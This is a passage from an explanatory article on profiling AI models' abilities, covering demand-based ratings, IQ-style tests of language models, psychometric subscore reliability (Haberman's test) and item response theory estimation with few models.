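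To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item, and settled large disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the result averaged 0.86 on an index called *r*<sub>WG</sub>, where 1 is perfect and values above 0.7 usually count as good. But the index penalizes small disagreements only slightly. It compares the variance of the ratings with the variance of random ones, so two raters who always differed by one level on a six-level scale would still score 0.83. GPT-4o could therefore average 0.86 and still often differ from the researchers by one level. The raters had also helped to develop the method, and outsiders might interpret the rubrics differently.

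The choice of AI annotator does not matter much if the annotator is capable enough. DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, agreed with the human ratings almost as well (0.83) and led to similarly accurate predictions. The much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B agreed less (0.74), and its ratings led to moderately less accurate predictions.

Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o had the easiest results to predict, probably because the researchers had removed items on which two AI graders disagreed about its answer. This left cleaner data for GPT-4o than for the others. GPT-4o was also the annotator, but circularity is a less likely explanation because its results were also the easiest to predict with two methods that did not use its ratings.

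### From ratings to abilities

To measure an ability, the researchers plot a model's success rate against the demand for that ability and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The ability is roughly the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. LLaMA-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and passed 62% of the items used to fit that curve. If someone repeated each of the 699 hardest items 500 times, the model's pass rate would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level of demand would not change.

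The method uses the area under the curve, which rules out negative abilities. If *a* is the level at which success is 50% and *s* is the steepness of the curve, the area is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> σ(*s*(*a* − *x*)) d*x* = ln(1 + exp(*sa*)) / *s*

With a steepness of 1, the area is 4.02 when *a* is 4, so the two definitions nearly agree for strong models. When *a* is 0.5, the area is 0.97, so the method overstates the ability of weak models with shallow curves.

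Most items demand several abilities at once. To isolate one, Zhou and colleagues use an item for an ability's curve only if the item demands no other ability at a higher level. The item about the 58-year-old man counts towards applied science but not towards logic. This rule doesn't fully separate abilities whose demands tend to rise together. Suppose most items with a science demand of 4 also have a logic demand of 4. A model that knows the science but reasons poorly will fail many of them, so its science curve will fall too early. The researchers acknowledge in their supplementary material that the curves depend on these correlations. A model's profile therefore depends on the mix of items, though not on which other models took the test.

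The profiles of the 15 models, which date from before 2025 or shortly after, differed in shape as well as level. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were stronger in logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also in picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The finding about other minds is tentative because it rests on only about 300 items. The best of these models, OpenAI's o1, already had abilities above 5 on some scales, where the battery has few items and the curves rely partly on an assumption that every model would fail at level 20. Today's leading models would need harder items for their profiles to be very informative.

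### Which model should get the new task?

Models A, B and C all scored 50% on the invented benchmark. Suppose that a new task has a demand of 5 for logical reasoning, 2 for science knowledge and 3 for verbal comprehension. Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for combining abilities and demands. It first works out the chance of meeting each demand separately, σ(ability − demand), and then averages these chances:

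*P* = [(1/*n*) Σ *p<sub>j</sub><sup>r</sup>*]<sup>1/*r*</sup>

If *r* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *r* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which one very low chance pulls down much further. The table uses the geometric mean and omits the formula's guessing term.

| Model | Logic | Science | Comprehension | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
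| B | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The profile shows that A is the best choice because B's reasoning falls two levels short. The ordinary average nearly hides this shortfall because B's surplus science knowledge offsets its weak reasoning.

These numbers are more useful for ranking the models than as probabilities. If the task required all three abilities and the chances were independent, A's chance of success would be their product, only 27%. On the real data, the best version of the formula (*r* = 0.25) rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 76% of the time, but its predicted success rates were off by about 11 percentage points on average. The geometric mean and the ordinary average both ranked items correctly 74% of the time, so we can learn little from these data about how far one ability can make up for another.

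For more accurate predictions, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each AI model, it learned to predict success on an item from its 18 demands and its guessing rating. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words in the question, and with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to predict the result from the question's text. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave the detailed figures in a preprint of the same title. The first number in each cell is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The number in brackets is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

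| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word summary | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.840 (4.3) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.788 (7.5) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (3.7) | 0.480 (11.4) | 0.692 (12.1) |

A benchmark average would score 0.5 on the first measure because it predicts the same chance of success for every item. On familiar tasks, a predictor using the demand ratings ranks items no better than the fine-tuned model, but it gives more accurate probabilities and trains in seconds instead of about 300 hours on a graphics processor. It ranks items better on unfamiliar material, which matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on a model for new work.

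But the averages combine very different results for different models. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings predicted GPT-4o's results clearly better than the fine-tuned model did (0.826 against 0.740). For o1, the strongest model, the two were almost equal (0.710 against 0.704), although the ratings still gave better probabilities. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to the shortage of very hard items.

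With only the six most useful of the 19 ratings, the random forest also predicted results on new benchmarks almost as well, scoring 0.742 compared with 0.747 for the full set. The ratings for unusualness, length and guessing, which don't measure any cognitive demand, reached 0.742 on familiar tasks by themselves. Much of what makes an item predictable therefore isn't specific to particular abilities. The choice of scales still matters somewhat, because the simple averaging formula did worse with two other classifications of tasks, scoring 0.70 with Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals and 0.67 with a list of common uses of AI.

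### Benchmarks that measure something else

Before any model takes a benchmark, the same ratings show how much of each ability it demands. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if the demand for that ability averages at least 2 and has a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the demand for every ability it isn't meant to measure averages below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria.

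| Benchmark | Supposed to measure | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | reasoning about time | everyday knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | medical calculation | finding details in a text |
| Civil Service Examination | logical reasoning | knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | knowledge of applied sciences |
| OmniMath | olympiad mathematics | logical reasoning, abstraction, finding details, identifying relevant information |

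These results are a good reason to distrust the labels, but the criteria are stricter than they seem. Although the researchers describe OmniMath's demands for knowledge of formal sciences, which include mathematics, as high, it fails the test for that knowledge, presumably because the demand levels vary too little. Even if every item had a demand of 4, a benchmark could still separate a model with an ability of 3, which would pass 27% of the items, from one with an ability of 5, which would pass 73%.

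An unwanted demand distorts the comparison between models only if some of them struggle to meet it. A developer who wants to know what a benchmark measures therefore needs both the ratings, to see what the items require, and the correlations in the previous section, to see which differences between models affect the scores.

### Profiles borrowed from human tests

Others have taken their lists of abilities directly from research on people. The usual source is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026),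 the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16 broad ones. Each of the ten remaining domains is worth 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
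| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the level more than doubled, from an average of 2.7 points to 5.7, and the scatter rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1. GPT-5 was much more capable but no more balanced. The two profiles correlate at 0.61, so the shape changed too, mostly because of large gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't show the scatter, the change in shape, or the lack of any progress on storing new memories.

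Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to remember anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes adding up the domain scores on similar grounds. A geometric mean is no better, because a zero in any domain makes the overall score zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a zero for storing memories, so both would score zero overall, and the thirty points of progress between them would be hidden. Publishing the ten domain scores separately avoids both problems.

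It is less clear that these are the right ten domains for a machine. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of ADeLe because they consider these abilities uninformative about AI systems. People have to hold a list of digits in mind to repeat it backwards, but a language model still has the list in its prompt, so the same task may test something else.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. The models generally scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory. But five scored below the first percentile on reasoning with pictures, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached only the tenth. An overall IQ score would combine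 these results into one number that describes neither the strengths nor the weakness accurately.

Because the human test was too easy in some areas and too hard in others, the researchers wrote their own, with 428 items in nine parts. Some of its memory items are 1,600 characters long, compared with a maximum of nine on the human test. They gave it to successive Gemini models from Google. The odds of a right answer were about ten times as high for Gemini 2.5 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and more than 50 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The statistical model assumed the same improvement on every part, so these odds describe only overall improvement. The evidence for uneven growth comes from the separate scores, where the models improved much more slowly at spotting what was missing from a picture than at verbal tasks.

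Scales based on what people find difficult may not fit AI models. The designers of the vocabulary part made items harder by choosing rarer words, as one would for people, but the AI models did about as well on rare words as on common ones. ADeLe's levels also depend on how many people could do a task. AI models succeed less often as ADeLe's demands rise, which suggests that the levels work for them on the whole, but the levels could still be wrong for particular kinds of item.

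### Does predicting a failure explain it?

Zhou and colleagues' best example of what an ability profile can explain is DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to reason at length. Its scores on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning ranged from 13.3% to 90.5%. Depending on the benchmark, one could claim that it reasons well or that it hardly reasons at all.

| Benchmark | Score | What the demands show |
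|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | low demands for reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | higher demands for reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more science knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | reasoning demands of about 4 to 5 |

The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. On this account, its ability profile is fixed, and its scores vary because the benchmarks require different levels of ability. The two middle scores, on OlymMATH Easy and GPQA, are almost the same but have different causes. This matters to a developer because better reasoning should help most with OlymMATH Easy, and more scientific knowledge with GPQA.

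The researchers describe this as causal explanation, but their predictions don't establish causes, because a feature can predict failure without causing it. If items that demand more science knowledge also tend to have confusing wording, the science rating will predict failures that the wording caused. The random forest would be just as accurate if the science demands had caused them. It also doesn't use the ability profile, since it learns directly from a model's successes and failures on the rated items. Its accuracy is therefore evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty, but only indirect evidence that the model has the 18 abilities.

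Testing a causal claim requires changing one demand while keeping the others the same. For GPQA, researchers could add the relevant scientific facts to each question, which would lower the demand for knowledge but not for reasoning. If the profile is right, DeepSeek's score should rise by a predictable amount, and a model that already knows the science should gain little.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote algebra problems about balanced scales in two versions, one in words and one in pictures, based on the same system of equations. Successive models nearly mastered the version in words but improved much more slowly on the pictures. Weak algebra can't explain that gap, so the models must have had trouble reading the pictures or using what they saw. The researchers suspect a limit in how the models are built, but also mention a shortage of visual training data. The profile shows where the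 weakness is, but finding its cause would require experiments on training.

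## When is a subscore worth reporting?

Each score in an ability profile is based on fewer items than the total, so it contains more measurement error. Educational testers face the same problem when a student wants to learn from a long exam which subjects to work on. They usually report subscores, or scores for parts of the test. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, set two conditions for reporting a subscore. It has to be reliable enough that its users aren't acting on measurement error, and it has to contain information that the rest of the test lacks. Many subscores don't meet both conditions.

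### Why differences are unreliable

Calling science a student's weak subject is a claim about the difference between two scores. If scores *x* and *y* are equally variable, the reliability of their difference is

*r<sub>D</sub>* = [½(*r<sub>xx</sub>* + *r<sub>yy</sub>*) − *r<sub>xy</sub>*] / (1 − *r<sub>xy</sub>*)

where *r<sub>xx</sub>* and *r<sub>yy</sub>* are the reliabilities of the two scores and *r<sub>xy</sub>* is the correlation between them. Suppose both reliabilities are 0.90 and the correlation is 0.80. If each score has a variance of 1, error makes up 0.10 of it. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.40. Subtraction cancels much of what the two scores have in common, but it doesn't cancel their errors, which add up to 0.20. Half of the variance in the difference is therefore error, and its reliability is only 0.50. If two such subscores have the same average and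 a group of students all score six points higher on one, we should expect the average gap to shrink to three points when they take an equivalent test.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, show how badly subscores based on few items can mislead students. They divided the mathematics and science items from an exam for future primary school teachers into three short forms, each with ten items per subject. On the first form, 384 people scored high in mathematics and low in science, so a tutor would probably have told them to study science. But on each of the other two forms, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Of the 373 people with the opposite pattern, only about half did better in science on another form. The mathematics items were easier on average, which probably explains why the 68% figure is higher.

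### Haberman's test

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes that a subscore adds value only if the observed subscore estimates a test taker's true subscore more accurately than the total score does. The true subscore is the average they would get over many equivalent versions of that part of the test. An unreliable subscore may therefore still be worth reporting if the total score gives an even less accurate estimate.

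Haberman measures accuracy by the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It is 0 if we simply guess the group average for everyone and 1 if the estimates are perfect. For the two estimates it equals

PRMSE from the subscore = *r<sub>s</sub>*

PRMSE from the total = ρ² × *r<sub>x</sub>*

Here *r<sub>s</sub>* and *r<sub>x</sub>* are the reliabilities of the subscore and the total, and ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The total has less error because it includes more items, but some of those items measure other things.

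Suppose the subscore has a reliability of 0.75 and the total 0.93. If their true scores correlate at 0.95, the total's PRMSE is 0.95² × 0.93 = 0.84. This is higher than the subscore's PRMSE of 0.75, so the total estimates the true subscore more accurately. If they correlate at 0.70, the total's PRMSE falls to 0.46 and the subscore is more accurate. The two are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.90.

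On the short forms of the teachers' exam, the total score measured science better than the science score did. People's science scores on the first form correlated at 0.42 with their science scores on the second, and at 0.50 with their total scores on the second. On the full exam, with 30 items per subject, only the mathematics score measured its subject better than the total did.

| Subject | PRMSE from subscore | PRMSE from total | PRMSE from both |
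|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The last column uses a weighted average of the subscore and the total, which is more accurate than either alone. Sinharay and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary candidate who got 12 of the 30 mathematics items right, compared with an average of 19.4, but whose total was close to average. Her estimated true score in mathematics is 13.1 based on her mathematics score alone, 18.3 based on her total alone, and 14.4 based on the weighted average. Weighted averages often add value when the plain subscore does not, but they are harder to explain, because a student's reading score then depends partly on how well the student writes.

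### How often do real subscores pass?

Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied Haberman's test to the subscores of 25 tests in use. On 16 of them no subscore passed, although several of those tests reported subscores anyway. The other nine each averaged at least 24 items per subscore, and only some of their subscores passed. In simulations, a subscore generally needed about 20 items and a correlation with the other subscores, corrected for measurement error, below about 0.85 to pass.

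One reason subscores fail is that testers often design a test to measure a single skill, then divide it up later because clients want more detail. Experts named seven areas of performance for iSkills, a test of skill with information and computers. But a factor analysis found only one factor, so the test reports only an overall score.

Adding items can't make a subscore worth reporting if the parts of the test measure nearly the same thing. A reading test for fifth-grade pupils had 55 items on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The subscore for the longer part had a reliability of 0.85, but the total score estimated the true score on that part slightly better, with a proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) of 0.87, because the true scores on the two parts correlated almost perfectly. For comprehension, the PRMSE was 0.78 using the total score and 0.59 using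 the subscore.

Test designers can predict the result before they build a full test. Feinberg and Wainer divide the subscore's PRMSE by the total's to get a value added ratio, which has to be above 1 for the subscore to pass. From simulations they derived an approximation:

Value added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51*r*<sub>1</sub> − 0.67*r*<sub>2</sub>

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the subscore's reliability and *r*<sub>2</sub> is its corrected correlation with the rest of the test. A subscore with a reliability of 0.90 passes if that correlation is below about 0.91. At a reliability of 0.75, the correlation must be below about 0.79. After rounding, the equation agreed with Haberman's full calculation for all 12 subscores on two professional exams. Only two of the six subscores on each exam passed.

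A subscore that passes may still have no practical use. Sinharay and colleagues found little evidence that subscores relate to anything outside the test, or that feedback based on them helps people improve. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that the reliability of a subscore's residual, the part that the total score doesn't predict, limits how much the subscore can add to predictions. If that reliability is 0.10, adding the subscore to the total can raise the share of variance explained in any outcome, such as later grades, by at most 10 percentage points.

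### The dispute over children's IQ profiles

Psychologists have argued longer about reading profiles from the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, which has about a dozen subtests. Popular guides tell them to look for subtests on which a child did much better or worse than the child's own average, work out which abilities could explain the pattern, and recommend suitable teaching. In 1990 McDermott, Fantuzzo and Glutting urged psychologists to "just say no" to this practice and interpret only the overall IQ.

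Advice about teaching is useful only if a child's strengths and weaknesses last. Watkins and Canivez (2004), in *Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite*, studied 579 students who took the WISC–III twice, 2.8 years apart on average, as part of assessments for special education. They used a standard guide's rules to look for strengths and weaknesses in 66 abilities, 12 measured by single subtests and 54 by combinations of subtests. They found about six strengths or weaknesses per student each time.

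They then compared the two occasions using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 if two classifications match perfectly and 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because two unrelated tests that each identify 10% of students as weak will agree on about 82% of students. The median kappa was −0.01 for the combinations and 0.02 for the single subtests, so a strength or weakness on the first occasion was almost no help in predicting the result on the second. By contrast, kappa was 0.52 for whether a student's IQ was below 70.

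Watkins and Canivez had found in earlier studies that the broader verbal and perceptual scores were stable. But in these students, a gap of 12 points or more between those two scores recurred no more often than expected by chance (kappa = −0.02). The difference between two fairly stable scores can therefore be unstable, as we would expect from the formula above. The sample was not random and did not include students who had left special education, so the results may not apply to all children.

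Defenders of profile reading reply that an overall IQ is misleading for a child with very uneven scores. Kaufman and Lichtenberger, who wrote the guide that Watkins and Canivez followed, describe the overall IQ in such cases as a summary of diverse abilities. This is a fair point about what the number means, but it can still predict well. Among 616 people with significantly uneven scores on the adult Wechsler test, overall IQ still strongly predicted academic achievement. The four broad factor scores together improved the prediction somewhat, but each one alone added very little.

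Kaufman also argued that a pattern becomes reliable when a psychologist's observations of the child support it. Watkins and Canivez answer that people are especially likely to make mistakes when they combine many pieces of evidence informally. A psychologist with several strengths and weaknesses to choose from can probably find an observation that fits one of them.

There is also some evidence that profiles have a biological basis. Riccio and Hynd found that children with a smaller left planum temporale, a brain region involved in understanding language, scored over 15 points higher on perceptual organisation than on verbal comprehension. This supports a contrast between two broad abilities in a group of children, where individual errors largely average out, but it does not justify interpreting dozens of narrow abilities in one child.

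### Breakdowns of AI benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks already break down their scores in some way. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 80% of the articles gave scores for subsets of the items, and 61% described the property they measured as having several components. But only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so at least six in ten published subset scores without either.

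These figures are approximate, because two reviewers assessing the same article agreed only moderately. The subsets also include groups of easy and hard items, which don't represent different abilities. Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure each component separately, which is sensible advice for planning a benchmark. Haberman's test would then show whether the scores are distinct and precise enough to publish.

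Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing one extra number, called HARMONY, to show whether an average represents performance across a benchmark. Their method first groups the items according to how similar a model's predicted answers are. If group *i* contains a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the items and the model's accuracy on it is *A<sub>i</sub>*, the group gets the weight

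*p<sub>i</sub>* ∝ *w<sub>i</sub>* exp(−((*A<sub>i</sub>* − μ)/*b*)²)

where μ is the model's overall accuracy and *b* depends on how widely the group accuracies typically vary. The weights add up to 1, and groups far from the average get less weight. With *k* groups, HARMONY is

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>* / log *k*

This is 1 when the weights are equal and approaches 0 when one group has nearly all the weight. The table shows four invented results, each with an overall accuracy of 65%.

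| Sizes of the four groups | Accuracy in each group | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 65%, 65%, 65%, 65% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 62%, 64%, 66%, 68% | 0.93 |
| Equal | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.93 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65%, 65%, 65%, 65% | 0.68 |

The second and third models have the same HARMONY because *b* grows with the spread, although one has a range of 6 points and the other 30. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend the measure to describe how performance is distributed, not how large the gaps are, but someone choosing a model usually cares about the size of the gaps. The last model has the lowest HARMONY even though its average matches its accuracy in every group. Low HARMONY can therefore mean that the benchmark has too many items of one kind, that the model is uneven, or both. The formula also treats each group's accuracy as exact, so chance differences between small groups can affect the result.

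Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed items that were very similar to one another. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable, while scores on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often changed considerably. This shows that some averages depend heavily on the mix of items. However, the researchers removed more items from benchmarks with low HARMONY, which would tend to produce larger changes anyway. A low value is a good reason to look at the separate scores, but HARMONY can't replace them.

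### Applying Haberman's test to AI models

None of the AI studies discussed so far applies Haberman's test, although a response matrix contains everything it requires. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Decide how to divide the items before looking at the results, then calculate every model's subscores and total.
2. Split each part into random halves and correlate the two half-scores across models. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the whole part is about 2*h*/(1 + *h*). Questions about the same passage should stay in the same half.
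3. Make a table of the subscores' variances and covariances. Multiply each variance by the subscore's reliability to remove measurement error, and leave the covariances as they are.
4. Add up the row for one subscore, square the sum, and divide it by the product of that subscore's corrected variance and the variance of the observed total. The result is the total's PRMSE.
5. Report the subscore if its reliability is higher than the total's PRMSE.

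For the comprehension part of the reading test, the row sums to 8.86 + 2.48 = 11.34. The total's variance is 66.15, so its PRMSE is 11.34² / (2.48 × 66.15) = 0.78, as given above.

Many AI benchmarks are much longer than school exams, which makes their subscores more precise. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test with *n* similar items as *nr*<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*<sub>1</sub>), where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the reliability of a single item. Haberman, Sinharay and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Subscores* with a one-item reliability of 0.15. The next table uses the same value for a benchmark with two equally variable parts. The table also assumes that true scores on the two parts correlate at 0.977, the corrected correlation that Paquin and Jain found between MMLU's STEM questions and the rest.

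| Items in each part | PRMSE from subscore | PRMSE from total | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.80 |

The subscore starts to estimate the true score better than the total does at about 240 items per part. With thousands of items, a subscore can therefore pass even if it is nearly identical to the total, and the difference between two such subscores can be quite reliable. But passing then means little, because even if both parts were free of error, the total would account for (1 + 0.977)/2, or 98.9%, of the variance in true STEM scores. If these have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, an estimate based on the total would typically be wrong by only 1.6 points. Analysts should report how much the subscore improves the estimate, as well as whether it passed.

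The result is very different for safety tests. Some reward refusing harmful requests and others reward answering harmless ones, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of around −0.7 between the two kinds. If two equally variable parts have a true correlation of −0.7, their total can account for at most 15% of the variance in either. Both subscores would easily qualify for reporting, and publishing only the total would hide most of what they measure.

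A subscore that adds little for most models can still matter for a few, such as Qwen2-72B on MMLU. Rios (2016), in *Identifying Examinees Who Possess Distinct and Reliable Subscores*, proposed first finding the test takers whose answers clearly don't fit a single ability, then applying Haberman's test to that group separately. Some test takers will look unusual only by chance. With a long benchmark, an analyst could use half the items to find the unusual models and the other half to check whether their profiles recur.

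The conclusion may also depend on which models the analyst included. Haberman's method uses reliabilities and correlations estimated from a sample, and *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that the method doesn't account for the uncertainty in those estimates. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, showed how to account for it with standard statistical tests. These tests matter most when the two PRMSEs are close, as they are for the two parts of MMLU.

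## Can these methods be trusted with so few models to test?

Psychometricians developed most of these tools for exams with thousands of test takers and a few dozen questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have many questions and few models to answer them. Suppose that 5,000 people take a 40-item exam and 50 AI models take a 5,000-item benchmark. The two produce similar amounts of data, 200,000 answers for the exam and 250,000 for the benchmark. But the two-parameter IRT model estimates a difficulty and a discrimination for every item, which means 80 parameters for the exam, with 2,500 answers per parameter, and 10,000 for the benchmark, with 25 answers per parameter.

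Fifty test takers is very few by the standards of human testing. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026), which adds response times to IRT, calls 500 people "a demanding but realistic lower level" for its simulations. A benchmark with 50 models can still estimate each model's ability well, because each one answers thousands of items, but its estimates of the items' properties will be poor. Errors in the item estimates usually matter less for an overall ranking, where many cancel out, than for a short test whose items were chosen using those estimates.

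### An item that splits the models perfectly

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. Suppose six models have abilities of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and an item has a difficulty of 0. The three stronger models pass and the three weaker ones fail. The table shows how probable this result is for different values of discrimination.

| Discrimination | Chance of this exact split |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
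| 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

The chance keeps rising towards 1 as discrimination increases, so no finite discrimination fits best. But the item may be ordinary. An item with a true discrimination of 1 still produces a perfect split 16% of the time, so a benchmark with 1,000 such items would have about 160 that looked perfect.

Perfect splits become rarer with more models, but they still occur whenever the top-ranked model is the only one to pass an item. Less extreme results also leave a wide margin of error. If we knew every model's ability exactly, the standard error of an item's discrimination would be about

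1/√(Σ (θ<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*)² *P<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *P<sub>i</sub>*))

where the sum runs over the models. The next table applies this formula, and the matching one for difficulty, to an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. It assumes that abilities follow a bell curve.

| Models | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
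| 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 30 models, an item with a true discrimination of 1 could easily get an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5. The errors in difficulty are almost as large, but difficulty usually varies more from item to item, so the estimates can still put most items in roughly the right order. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, similarly reports that difficulty was the most stable item property across languages, and that on MMLU only the one-parameter model gave reliable results.

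Choosing the items with the highest estimated discriminations makes the problem worse, because it favours items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Priors reduce this effect. On one safety benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the top items kept 68% of their discrimination in a fresh half of the models with priors, and 28% without. But with very few models, estimates that use priors reflect the analyst's assumption more than the models' answers.

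### Testing the estimation methods

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied these problems with simulated data in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Because the true abilities and item properties are known in simulated data, researchers can measure how far off the estimates are. They took realistic values from six widely used language model benchmarks and generated answers from three common IRT models. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four estimation methods from recent benchmark studies.

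| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Finds the best-fitting item values, averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws a large sample of plausible values for all the unknowns |
| Variational inference | Replaces the full range of plausible values with a simpler approximation |
| Neural pseudo-Siamese estimator | Trains two linked neural networks, one for the AI models and one for the items |

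No method worked well everywhere. The classical ones could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the faster ones sometimes gave unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers too few to recover item properties well. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou and colleagues used the neural method with only 12 models, so their results for single items are best treated as suggestions about which questions to reread.

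Jiang and colleagues advise analysts to test their own analysis in the same way:

1. Fit the IRT model to the real answers.
2. Treat the fitted abilities and item properties as the truth, and use them to generate new answers for the same number of models and items.
3. Fit the IRT model again to the new answers.
4. Compare the new estimates with the values that generated the data.

Bulut followed this advice with invented leaderboards similar to the one for SWE-bench Verified. Each had 15 language models and 6 scaffolds and included either 30% or 60% of the 90 possible pairs, or about 27 or 54 runs. The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This is consistent with the warning about 30 test takers, because Bulut's equation gives every task the same discrimination and leaves only difficulty to estimate. Finer quantities were estimated less accurately, and in the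 hardest conditions the estimated scaffold effects correlated at only 0.57 with the true ones. Adding runs helped, but adding tasks made little difference.

A check of this kind can be too optimistic. Suppose that true discriminations have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.48. The estimates will have a standard deviation of 0.69, because the errors add to the spread. If an analyst runs the simulation with these estimates as the true values, the simulated estimates will correlate with them at 0.82, but the correlation between the original estimates and the real true values is only 0.72. The simulation also assumes that the fitted equation is right, so it can't detect problems such as half the models being copies of one another.

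Checks on real data have their own weaknesses. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the analysis leaving out one model at a time. Average correlations with the original estimates were at least 0.97 on every benchmark, which they took as evidence that 12 models were enough. But the analyses would agree closely anyway because they share 11 models. Even if every answer were a coin toss, an item's failure rate among all 12 models would correlate at √(11/12) = 0.96 with its failure rate among 11 of them.

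Comparing separate groups of models is a better test. Paquin and Jain estimated MMLU's difficulties from two non-overlapping groups of 500 models, and the results correlated at 0.992. If we apply the usual formula for test length to the number of models, the estimates from two separate groups would correlate at about 0.88 with 30 models each and about 0.75 with 12. Difficulties estimated from a dozen models are therefore informative, but much less stable than leaving out one model suggests.

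### Copies, clusters and related questions

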